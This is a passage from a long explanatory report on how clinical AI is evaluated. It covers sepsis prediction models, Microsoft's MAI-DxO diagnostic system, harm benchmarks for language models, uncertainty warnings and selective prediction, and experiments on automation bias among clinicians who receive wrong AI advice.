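The figures also depend on what counts as one prediction. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, but the table counts each hospital stay once. When Wong and colleagues counted every score separately, only about one in 69 high scores in Michigan was followed by sepsis within four hours. A nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside now needs this per-score figure, while the per-stay figure is more useful for listing patients to watch.

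### Microsoft's simulated cases

A doctor making a diagnosis has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, whereas a sepsis model only outputs a number. Microsoft's MAI-DxO makes these decisions by having a language model play a panel of experts. It asks about the patient's history, orders tests and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). In Microsoft's evaluation, published in *Science* in October 2026, each simulated case opens with a short summary, and a second language model reveals further findings only on request.

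EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

MAI-DxO would have met a fixed requirement of 80% accuracy, but no group of doctors in the study would have, including those working on ordinary emergencies. Doctors like these treat patients every day, so it makes little sense to hold software to a high absolute score that they don't meet. But the doctors' score is also a weak standard, because it rose by 14 percentage points when they could look things up, and they were generalists working alone on cases that a hospital would normally give to specialists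 or a team. The study did not measure how a team would have done. It is fair to conclude that MAI-DxO is much better than an unaided generalist at this task, which matters most where no specialist is available.

The emergency result matters more for most hospitals. If 1 patient in 100 resembled the journal cases and the rest resembled the emergency cases, the system's overall accuracy would be 80.03%, so its score on the rare cases would hardly affect that figure. In both percentages, a missed heart attack also counts the same as a missed sprain. To judge whether the system was safe, a hospital would need to know which diagnoses it missed in the remaining 20% of emergency cases.

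Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that accuracy depends heavily on the underlying language model, and that Microsoft's panel method helps less in emergency cases. The scores therefore apply only to the combination of software tested, and the system needs to be tested again if the language model changes. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and doctors will independently assess the same patients.

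An earlier study at the same hospital used real emergency records instead of a simulation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* reports that o1, an older OpenAI model, read the notes of 76 patients. At triage, when the least information was available, it gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50% for two physicians. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public for *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". However, the model's lead over the better physician was only nine patients, and the physicians also worked from records rather than examining patients.

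### Counting harmful advice and omissions

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to catch errors such as naming the right disease but omitting the test that the patient needs next. They have since extended it to models from 2026. They took 100 of the questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford and rewrote them so that nobody could identify the patients. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 (should not be done) to 9 (should be done). In a simplified example, a good answer for a urinary infection includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back, while an opioid prescription counts as harmful.

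An answer has potential for severe harm if it leaves out an action that all three physicians considered vital or recommends one that they all considered severely harmful. Twenty recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering gave such answers in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, with the clinical tools doing best. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

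Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. The safest system cut that rate by about 92%, and the least safe by a third. Few patients must choose between a chatbot and no care, so for most the relevant comparison is with the advice their own doctor would give.

The omission figures are probably somewhat too high. A language model grades the answers. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but it often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. General-purpose models also did better when prompts asked for complete answers, which suggests that some omissions came from brevity rather than missing knowledge, though a hurried doctor may still not notice what was left out.

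Other benchmarks define harm differently, so their rates aren't comparable. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four older models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions. *No-Harm-Jury* replaces the physicians with a jury of language models, which makes grading much cheaper, but the jury may overlook the same things as the model it is judging.

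### Why a high score can mislead

The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could raise its score because the doctor had recognised the illness. In stored records this looks like successful prediction, but the doctor would learn nothing new from the alert. To check for this, Wong and colleagues discarded every score that came after clinicians had first ordered antibiotics, a blood lactate test or a culture. The second version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, while the first version's fell more.

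Written cases can give away the answer if they include the doctor's reasoning. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 language models by adding misleading reasoning from a clinician to the case. The models' diagnoses became less accurate, and they repeated some of the clinician's harmful suggestions. Across runs, 11 of the 21 consistently repeated at least one suggestion from the most dangerous category, those that could kill the patient. If the notes in a test set mostly point towards the right diagnosis, a model that follows them will seem more accurate than it is.

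A model may also have seen the test cases during training. This may be a concern with the journal cases in Microsoft's study, because they come from a published series. Wu and colleagues kept some of their cases private for this reason. When they deliberately trained two models on the public cases, both scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. None of the models they were comparing showed that pattern.

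Wu and colleagues cite research in which models scored well on medical imaging benchmarks without being given the images. The text of the questions must have contained enough clues to answer many of them, so a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a model can read a scan. The skin-lesion classifier that relied on rulers used a similar shortcut.

One way to look for shortcuts is to change details that shouldn't matter. For each of the 100 cases, specialists approved ten changes that left the right advice the same, such as an extra item in the medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases, but performance fell less for the clinical tools than for the general-purpose models.

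Test sets rarely match the patients a hospital will see. Journals choose cases because they are baffling, and the Stanford questions came from outpatients who were mostly not acutely ill. *Transforming sepsis management* warns that scores for sepsis models also depend on whether researchers balanced the data by adjusting the mix of ill and healthy patients. If half the patients in the test set were ill, the model from the first worked example would have a positive predictive value of 90% instead of 8.3%.

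**Doubtful reference diagnoses.** If 10% of the stored diagnoses are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and a model that has learned to make the same mistakes can score 100%. Sepsis diagnoses are especially prone to this problem because researchers usually identify sepsis by applying rules to the record. The rules in the four-site study required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated counted as not having it. An alert that persuaded a doctor to order both could also help the patient meet the rules, and the alert would then count as correct, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived.

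Some of the second version's advantage may also come from its training on the definition of sepsis used in the test. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, which Wong and colleagues also used to score both versions.

A model's average accuracy can hide weak results for some patients. Wong and colleagues checked the second version of the sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no large differences beyond those expected from each group's sepsis rate. The difference between patients who arrive with sepsis and those who develop it in hospital may be more worrying. Most cases began in the emergency department at Emory and MetroHealth, where the model did best, while most began later at Michigan and Oregon. The researchers suspect that the model is worse at detecting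 sepsis that starts in hospital, but they did not score the two groups separately.

Language models can do worse on some topics than on others. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 0.7 across ten emergency scenarios but 1.8 across nine on harm reduction, which means making risky behaviour such as drug use safer. Claude Opus averaged 0.5 and 0.7. Most of these scores come from a single answer per scenario, so small differences mean little. In one harm-reduction scenario, however, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while four of the other five models scored 0.2 or less.

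### The case for testing on stored cases anyway

Defenders of these tests can accept these criticisms and still run the tests first, because they are cheap and easy to repeat. Wu and colleagues scored 45 language models and 4 clinical tools on the same cases, and no hospital could run 49 trials. Developers also replace language models every few months, often before a trial of the old version could finish. Stored cases allow direct comparison between versions of a model, as they did for Epic's.

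The tests are also more useful for rejecting models than for approving them. Most of the flaws above inflate scores, so a model that does badly despite them is unlikely to do well on a ward. The Michigan result was a good reason not to rely on the first Epic model there, even without a trial. However, a strict grader or a faulty reference diagnosis can make a good model look bad. Failure at one hospital also doesn't prove that a model will fail at another, but a hospital can check by testing the model on its own records before switching on the alerts.

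Many hospitals skip that step, according to Wong and colleagues. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model.

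## Whether warning signals catch errors in stored cases

A warning signal is useful if it flags wrong answers more often than right ones. Researchers can test this on stored cases by ranking a model's answers by uncertainty and checking which are wrong. In most tests, the uncertain answers contained more than their share of errors, but the signals still missed many errors in confident answers. Results were worst for rare conditions and for data unlike the training data, and some depended on which measure the researchers chose.

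### Rare conditions

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* tested models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. The best standard design, MedFuse, combines health records with chest X-rays and had an average AUC of 0.739. The researchers then withheld its least certain predictions and averaged the AUC of the rest over a range of cutoffs. The AUC fell to 0.705, although they had expected it to rise. It also fell for two other models that combined both kinds of data and for models that used only records or only X-rays. The results tended to be worse for conditions where the model gave low probabilities to patients who had the condition, and these were mostly the less common conditions.

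A lower AUC does not prove that the warnings picked out the wrong patients, though. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition. A well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 50% risk, and 50 of them are ill. It gives the other 900 a 5.6% risk, and 50 of them are ill too. Here is what happens if the hospital withholds the 100 least certain predictions, which are the ones at 50%:

| | All 1,000 patients | The 900 whom the model still answers |
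|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Error rate | 10% | 5.6% |

The AUC drops to chance because all the remaining patients have the same predicted risk. But the error rate nearly halves, and doctors now review the patients most likely to be ill. Whether the warnings appear to work therefore depends on which measure is used. The model still classifies 50 ill patients as healthy with high confidence.

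The study's calibration figures need similar care. MedFuse had an average calibration error of 2.1 percentage points overall, but 49.2 points among patients who had the condition in question. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, but any model of a rare condition will look bad when scored only on the patients who turned out to have it. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk and ten of them fall ill, its prediction was right, even though it was 90 points too low for those ten. The figure is still a useful reminder that a model with an excellent average can predict low risks for most of the patients who are ill.

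Temperature scaling did not help. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the AUC after withholding to 0.764, but the gains varied between conditions and were seldom statistically significant.

When one class is rare, overall accuracy can also hide the fact that a model has learned almost nothing. The tumour grader in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* was right on 74% of 1,032 image slices, but calling every slice high-grade would have scored 79%. It recognised only 19 of the 212 low-grade slices, and its average accuracy across the two grades was 49.9%, about what guessing would achieve. The study reports no uncertainty scores for the grader, so it does not show whether warnings would have exposed the problem.

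The same study did test warnings on a separate model that sorts brain images into three tumour types and "no tumour". It classified 96.6% of 1,000 images correctly. The software withheld an answer if the top probability was below 60% or the entropy was above 1. This removed 18 answers, 12 of them wrong, and lowered the error rate from 3.4% of all answers to 2.2% of those remaining. If all 18 had been wrong, the rate would have fallen to 1.6%. The warnings therefore flagged mostly wrong answers, but they missed 22 of the 34 errors. The result may also overstate how well the method works, because there is no record of whether the cutoffs were chosen using the test images.

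### Confidence against transparency

If an opaque model is harder to check, a hospital might let a more transparent one act on more cases without review. Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, tested a rule of this kind on 15,000 intensive-care patients. It lets a prediction go ahead without review if

0.60 × C + 0.44 × E + 0.16 × S ≥ 0.70

C is the model's confidence, E is a computed score for the quality of its explanation, and S is a score for agreement with guidelines. At the average values of E and S in the main test, the rule requires a confidence of about 71%. If E were 0.9, the required confidence would be 33%. Every prediction would then pass, however uncertain, because the chosen answer to a yes/no question always has a confidence of at least 50%. No model in the study scored above 0.40 on E, so this flaw never showed up in the results.

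In the main test, the model predicted which of 1,000 patients would stay in intensive care for more than 72 hours, and it was wrong about 222 of them. The rule sent 235 predictions to a person, and 81 of those were wrong. Sending the 235 least confident predictions instead would have caught 82 errors, and sending 235 at random would have caught about 52. Choosing by confidence alone gave the same decision as the rule for 99.4% of predictions in this test and for all predictions in 18 other tests.

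Transparency made no difference because the explanation scores hardly varied between patients. Software wrote each explanation by filling in a template, and the score depended mostly on which factors appeared in the template. The study therefore cannot show whether good explanations of individual cases would reveal errors that confidence misses. Three physicians also rated 50 explanations, and their ratings did not correlate with the computed score. That comparison is also weak, because some explanations described normal temperatures as fever and the physicians already knew whether each prediction was right.

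In the main test, the model gave two patients the same 42.7% chance of a long stay and predicted a short stay for both. It was right about a 94-year-old with normal kidney function but wrong about a 59-year-old with severely abnormal kidney results who was receiving drugs to support blood pressure. Both cases went to a person for review under the rule, and that person might well have told them apart. But 141 of the 222 errors were not reviewed, including one for a patient with normal kidney function and vital signs for whom the model was 78% confident of a short stay.

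The next table compares these warnings with those of the brain-image classifier. It also includes a model that predicts death in hospital, which Yu and colleagues trained on patients from one Boston hospital and tested on patients from that hospital and about 200 others in the US. If cases were withheld at random, the percentage of errors caught would match the percentage of cases withheld.

| What the model predicts | Cases withheld | Errors caught | Error rate among the rest |
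|---|---|---|---|
| Type of brain tumour | 1.8% | 35% | 2.2% |
| Death, in the Boston hospital | 10.9% | 44% | 5.5% |
| Death, in about 200 other hospitals | 19.6% | 62% | 5.4% |
| Stay over 72 hours | 23.5% | 36% | 18.4% |

The warnings about length of stay caught only about one and a half times as many errors as random referral. The mortality model's warnings did better and kept most of their ability to flag errors at other hospitals, although the model referred nearly twice as many cases there. A warning signal can therefore still work after a shift, but the number of cases referred may change.

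### What an error budget can hide

Yu and colleagues also tried selective prediction with a guaranteed error limit. They used some of the test patients to set the confidence cutoff. With a 10% limit, the mortality models could make 86% to 97% of their predictions without review.

Without a separate limit on missed deaths, this result is little evidence that the models are safe to use unsupervised. Only about 9% to 11% of the patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would meet the budget or come close.

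The guarantee was much harder to meet for long stays, which are more common, at 32% of patients in the main test. With a 20% budget, the method let through an average of only 15% of predictions, and it found no acceptable cutoff in half of 1,000 random splits of the data. With a 10% budget, it found a cutoff in only one of the 1,000 splits.

The transparency rule had let through 77% of the same predictions with 18.4% errors, which is also under 20%. The calibration method requires stronger evidence that the true error rate is below the limit. With 500 calibration patients, an observed rate of 18.4% is too close to 20% to establish that, especially since the software tries 26 cutoffs and must allow for one passing by luck. More calibration patients would let more predictions through. Still, the method worked as a safeguard should, by showing that the hospital did not yet have enough evidence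 to leave this model unsupervised.

### Language models that seldom abstain

A language model can abstain when it is uncertain, but it often answers anyway. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this with multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and a commercial question bank. They used four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with key facts removed, and one with both changes. They measured uncertainty by the size of the conformal prediction set.

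Adding the option to abstain increased uncertainty much more than removing the facts did. Part of the increase may occur only because the set has one more answer to include. The small effect of removing facts is more worrying, because a model should become much less sure when a question leaves out the finding that separates two diagnoses. However, another language model chose which facts to remove, so some questions may still have been answerable.

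Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining. Showing the models worked examples or telling them to reason step by step also made little difference. A developer who wants more abstentions should therefore start by explicitly offering the option, which takes almost no effort. Patients' questions don't come with a list of answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller in conversation.

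Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* that current models often commit to an answer even when they can abstain, according to Yang and Wu (2026) in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*. Testoni and Calixto (2026) report in *Mind the Gap* that the reliability of a model's uncertainty estimates varies with the clinical specialty and the type of question. So a hospital that has checked a model's warnings on cardiology questions should not assume that they work in dermatology.

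Abstaining may also be the wrong response when one more fact would settle the diagnosis. Yang and Wu gave three models the choice of diagnosing, asking for another fact or referring the case to a clinician. They presented each of 50 synthetic patients with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the evidence, for a total of 200 situations. They did not tell the models how much evidence remained.

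The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. With all the evidence revealed, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more evidence in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Changing the model could therefore greatly change how many cases reach a clinician. These figures do not show which model was the most prudent, because there is no agreed right action for each situation.

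The researchers then examined whether Qwen asked useful questions. In 105 situations, they compared the fact it requested with one picked at random from those still hidden:

| After one more fact | Requested by Qwen | Picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Gave a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Correct, among diagnoses given | 64.8% | 66.7% |

Qwen diagnosed more patients after receiving the requested fact, but its diagnoses were no more accurate. The difference in correct diagnoses could easily be due to chance.

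The option to ask also did not make Qwen safer overall. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it gave 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With the extra options, 14 of the wrong ones became a correct diagnosis or a referral, but Qwen no longer gave 43 of the correct ones. Other cases shifted in both directions, so the overall rate of wrong diagnoses changed by only one percentage point. The test was small, used invented patients, and let a model ask only one question from a fixed list. The result is a good reason to test a model's questions as well as its answers, but it is only weak evidence against letting models ask them.

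### Training a model to state its confidence

Models that answer questions about medical images usually state high confidence whether they are right or wrong. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, tried to correct this in two small models through training. They asked each model the same questions with either the real image or a black one, and with either the original wrong options or substitutes. They collected ten answers to each version to measure how often the model was right. They then trained the model's stated confidence to match that rate, and to drop when blacking out the image made the answers worse.

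The table gives results for MedGemma-4B after training on the first of three sets of questions. The AUC here is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

| Questions | Accuracy after training | Calibration error, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA, used for training | 80.5% | 0.146, 0.184 | 0.628, 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.445, 0.097 | 0.533, 0.640 |
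| MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 0.656, 0.184 | 0.486, 0.514 |

Stated confidence became very good at separating right answers from wrong ones on new questions from the training set's source, but it lost most of that ability on the other two sets. Judging by calibration error would give almost the opposite impression, because the error rose slightly where stated confidence worked best and fell sharply on MedXpertQA, where stated confidence was barely better than guessing. A model that is usually wrong can become better calibrated just by lowering its confidence in every answer.

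*OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) changed the form of the output instead. Its model gives a probability for each answer on a list, whereas an ordinary language model writes the answer as text. Accuracy was about the same on most tasks, but the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.08 for image classification and from 0.30 to 0.01 for chest X-ray findings.

The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. The text-writing model did not produce probabilities of this kind, so the researchers reconstructed them from how likely it was to write each possible answer. In 126 cell-counting tasks, the reconstruction never ranked the correct count first, even though the counts the model wrote were slightly closer to the truth than OmniMed-Jev's. All the test images also came from the same sources as the training images, which is a serious gap in the evidence given the MedGemma results.

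### Where warnings worked

Some of the best results come from narrow imaging tasks. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues applied conformal prediction to software that detects cancer in prostate biopsies. On 794 biopsies from the laboratory and scanner that had supplied the training data, the software alone made 14 errors. With conformal prediction it made one, and it flagged 22% of the biopsies as unreliable. On unusual kinds of prostate tissue, errors fell from 25% to 2%, but the software flagged 80% of the samples. Errors fell because most of the samples went back to pathologists, which is right for patients but leaves little reason to use the software on such tissue.

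Google researchers published CoDoC, a learning-to-defer system, in 2023. On stored cases from UK breast screening, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers without missing more cancers, and it reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Holding missed cancers constant makes this result convincing, given how rare cancer is in screening.

In 2025, Fang and colleagues showed that a hospital may be able to add warnings to a product it cannot inspect. They ran an ensemble of separately trained models alongside a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain and used agreement with the detector as a measure of confidence. On 2,919 scans, this sorted the detector's outputs into confidence levels that could guide how carefully a radiologist checked each one.

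*CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result outside imaging. The method adjusts a language model that predicts events such as death from a patient's notes. It trains the model to be less certain where it tends to be wrong, and pulls each predicted risk towards the event rate among similar patients. For death within a week of leaving hospital, CURA lowered the error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage, from 0.8% to 0.2%. An ordinary ensemble lowered it only to 0.7%. CURA also reduced the average error rate on the four other tasks, though on three of them the model predicted the outcome poorly, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.64.

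Only 0.88% of patients died within the week, and this rarity affects these numbers too. One of the study's measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). CURA lowered the score from 0.032 to 0.015, where lower is better, but giving every patient the same 0.88% risk would score about 0.009. CURA's probabilities were therefore less accurate overall than using the average risk for everyone, probably because the training gave deaths extra weight, which inflated the predicted risks. A hospital could use CURA's ranking to decide which patients to review, but it should recalibrate the probabilities before treating them as actual risks.

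Wang and colleagues also counted the patients who had the event but whom the model had confidently rated as low-risk. CURA had the lowest rate of such false reassurance in four of the five tasks. This measure includes only patients who had the event, so good results on the many survivors cannot mask failures. A model could still do well on it by rating everyone as high-risk, so the study also compared how many deaths per 1,000 patients each method would miss if the model handled its most certain cases alone. CURA missed fewer than the other methods at most levels of automation. All the notes came from the Boston hospital that also supplied the records for *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, so hospitals elsewhere would need to repeat the test on their own notes.

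## Experiments with clinicians using AI advice

Tests on stored cases leave out the clinician, who may follow a wrong output, reject a right one or misread a warning. To study this, researchers give clinicians written cases or images with known diagnoses and vary the advice that comes with them. Each clinician may judge some cases alone and others with a model's help, or the researchers may assign groups at random to different kinds of advice. Some of the advice is wrong because the researchers either keep a model's real mistakes or add their own.

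Most of these experiments are about automation bias, which means accepting a machine's wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms. In errors of commission, clinicians follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In errors of omission, they fail to act because the software did not prompt them.

The measured harm from wrong AI advice depends on whether researchers compare it with no advice or with correct advice. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly without advice, 85% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Wrong advice then lowers their accuracy by 15 percentage points. The gap between correct and wrong advice is 30 points, but half of that is the benefit of correct advice. An experiment in which every doctor gets advice can measure only the 30-point gap.

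### Wrong advice

Some of the largest drops come from an experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?* by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale and saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
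|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The figures cover only cases where the radiologists saw a suggestion, right or wrong, so they do not measure how the radiologists would have done unaided.

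*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course in using AI, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians were offered the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

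| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups were offered sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the group given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on reasoning in the other three. Part of that difference comes from missing the good advice the other group was offered, but the trial had no group without ChatGPT to measure how much. The trial shows that a course like the one the participants took is not enough to make physicians reliable at spotting errors. It cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

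Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing to fail. Without AI advice, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while models that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

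At those rates, AI advice would still improve clinicians' average accuracy if the advice was biased in fewer than about one case in five. But the average would not show who was harmed, and a model like the one above would make all its errors on patients over 80.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level. The review reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to check. This is a problem for hospitals because advice is most valuable to people who cannot easily work out the answer themselves.

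One recent experiment seems to contradict all this. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed each of 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs of skin conditions, with AI advice that was right about 79% of the time. The advice raised the share of correct first-choice diagnoses by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice did almost no harm. Xu and colleagues credit the physicians' expertise, and note that 320 medical students given the same task relied on the AI more.

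However, the physicians' unaided accuracy was only 11.5%, so wrong advice could not lower it much. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis would be no less accurate. The result is therefore weak evidence that physicians would resist wrong advice on cases they can usually diagnose.

### Explanations

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether showing clinicians the basis for a model's output would help them notice when that basis was bad. Half the participants received heat maps of the chest X-rays. With the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density when the model was relying on age, which should have been a strong clue. Participants who saw the maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, according to Healthcare Dive, and the difference was not statistically significant.

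With the reasonably accurate model, clinicians who saw heat maps gained 4.4 points, compared with 2.9 for those who did not. Explanations had a similar effect in a 2022 experiment by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere. They gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays each, with right advice for six and wrong advice for two. Some physicians saw a box around the area presented as relevant, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also accepted the advice faster, whether or not it was right.

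Explaining a model's prediction sometimes adds almost nothing to clinicians' accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with the model's prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and an explanatory heat map. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

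*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations raised clinicians' accuracy, but it tested only correct advice, so anything that made clinicians more willing to accept advice would have looked like an improvement.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The outputs included GPT-4's real mistakes. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. The gains from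 the other two formats, 5.0 and 2.5 points, were not statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model only partly support this. The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct:

| Output shown | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
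|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw a list, but no more often than those who saw little or no explanation. They did better than this last group because they accepted more of the right diagnoses and received better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

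The clearest warning about persuasive explanations concerns the public. Xu and colleagues also asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Unaided, they were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how AI advice changed that, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a prediction and confidence level | +8.6 | −14.6 |
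| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Because the AI was right 10 times out of 12, they produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction. If the effects stayed the same, written explanations would still be the better choice on average as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But this calculation gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a needless visit to a doctor, and most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

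The order was reversed for primary care physicians, who did best with a prediction alone, Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. But they did about 8 points better than with written explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Written explanations also appeared to make physicians' confidence track their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could help a physician decide when to ask a colleague.

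### Showing clinicians that the model is unsure

In selective prediction, a model withholds its less reliable outputs. Researchers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that clinicians handle the withheld cases as if no AI existed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians from nine US states and the same three causes of breathing failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the researchers had marked at least one prediction as potentially harmful. One group saw these predictions, and the other saw the message "the model defers to you" instead.

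The results for those predictions were:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Untreated, among patients who needed the treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treated, among patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra needless treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other diseases.

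The difference between 62% and 55% could be chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. If both effects are real, a hospital that refers 200 decisions to clinicians should expect about 90 errors, rather than the 76 predicted from their unaided accuracy. The same doubt applies to results for systems such as CoDoC, which defers to radiologists in breast screening, because those results come from stored cases.

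The experiment also gave the model an unrealistic advantage, because the software used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. Real warning signals miss many errors, so clinicians using a real system would see some wrong predictions.

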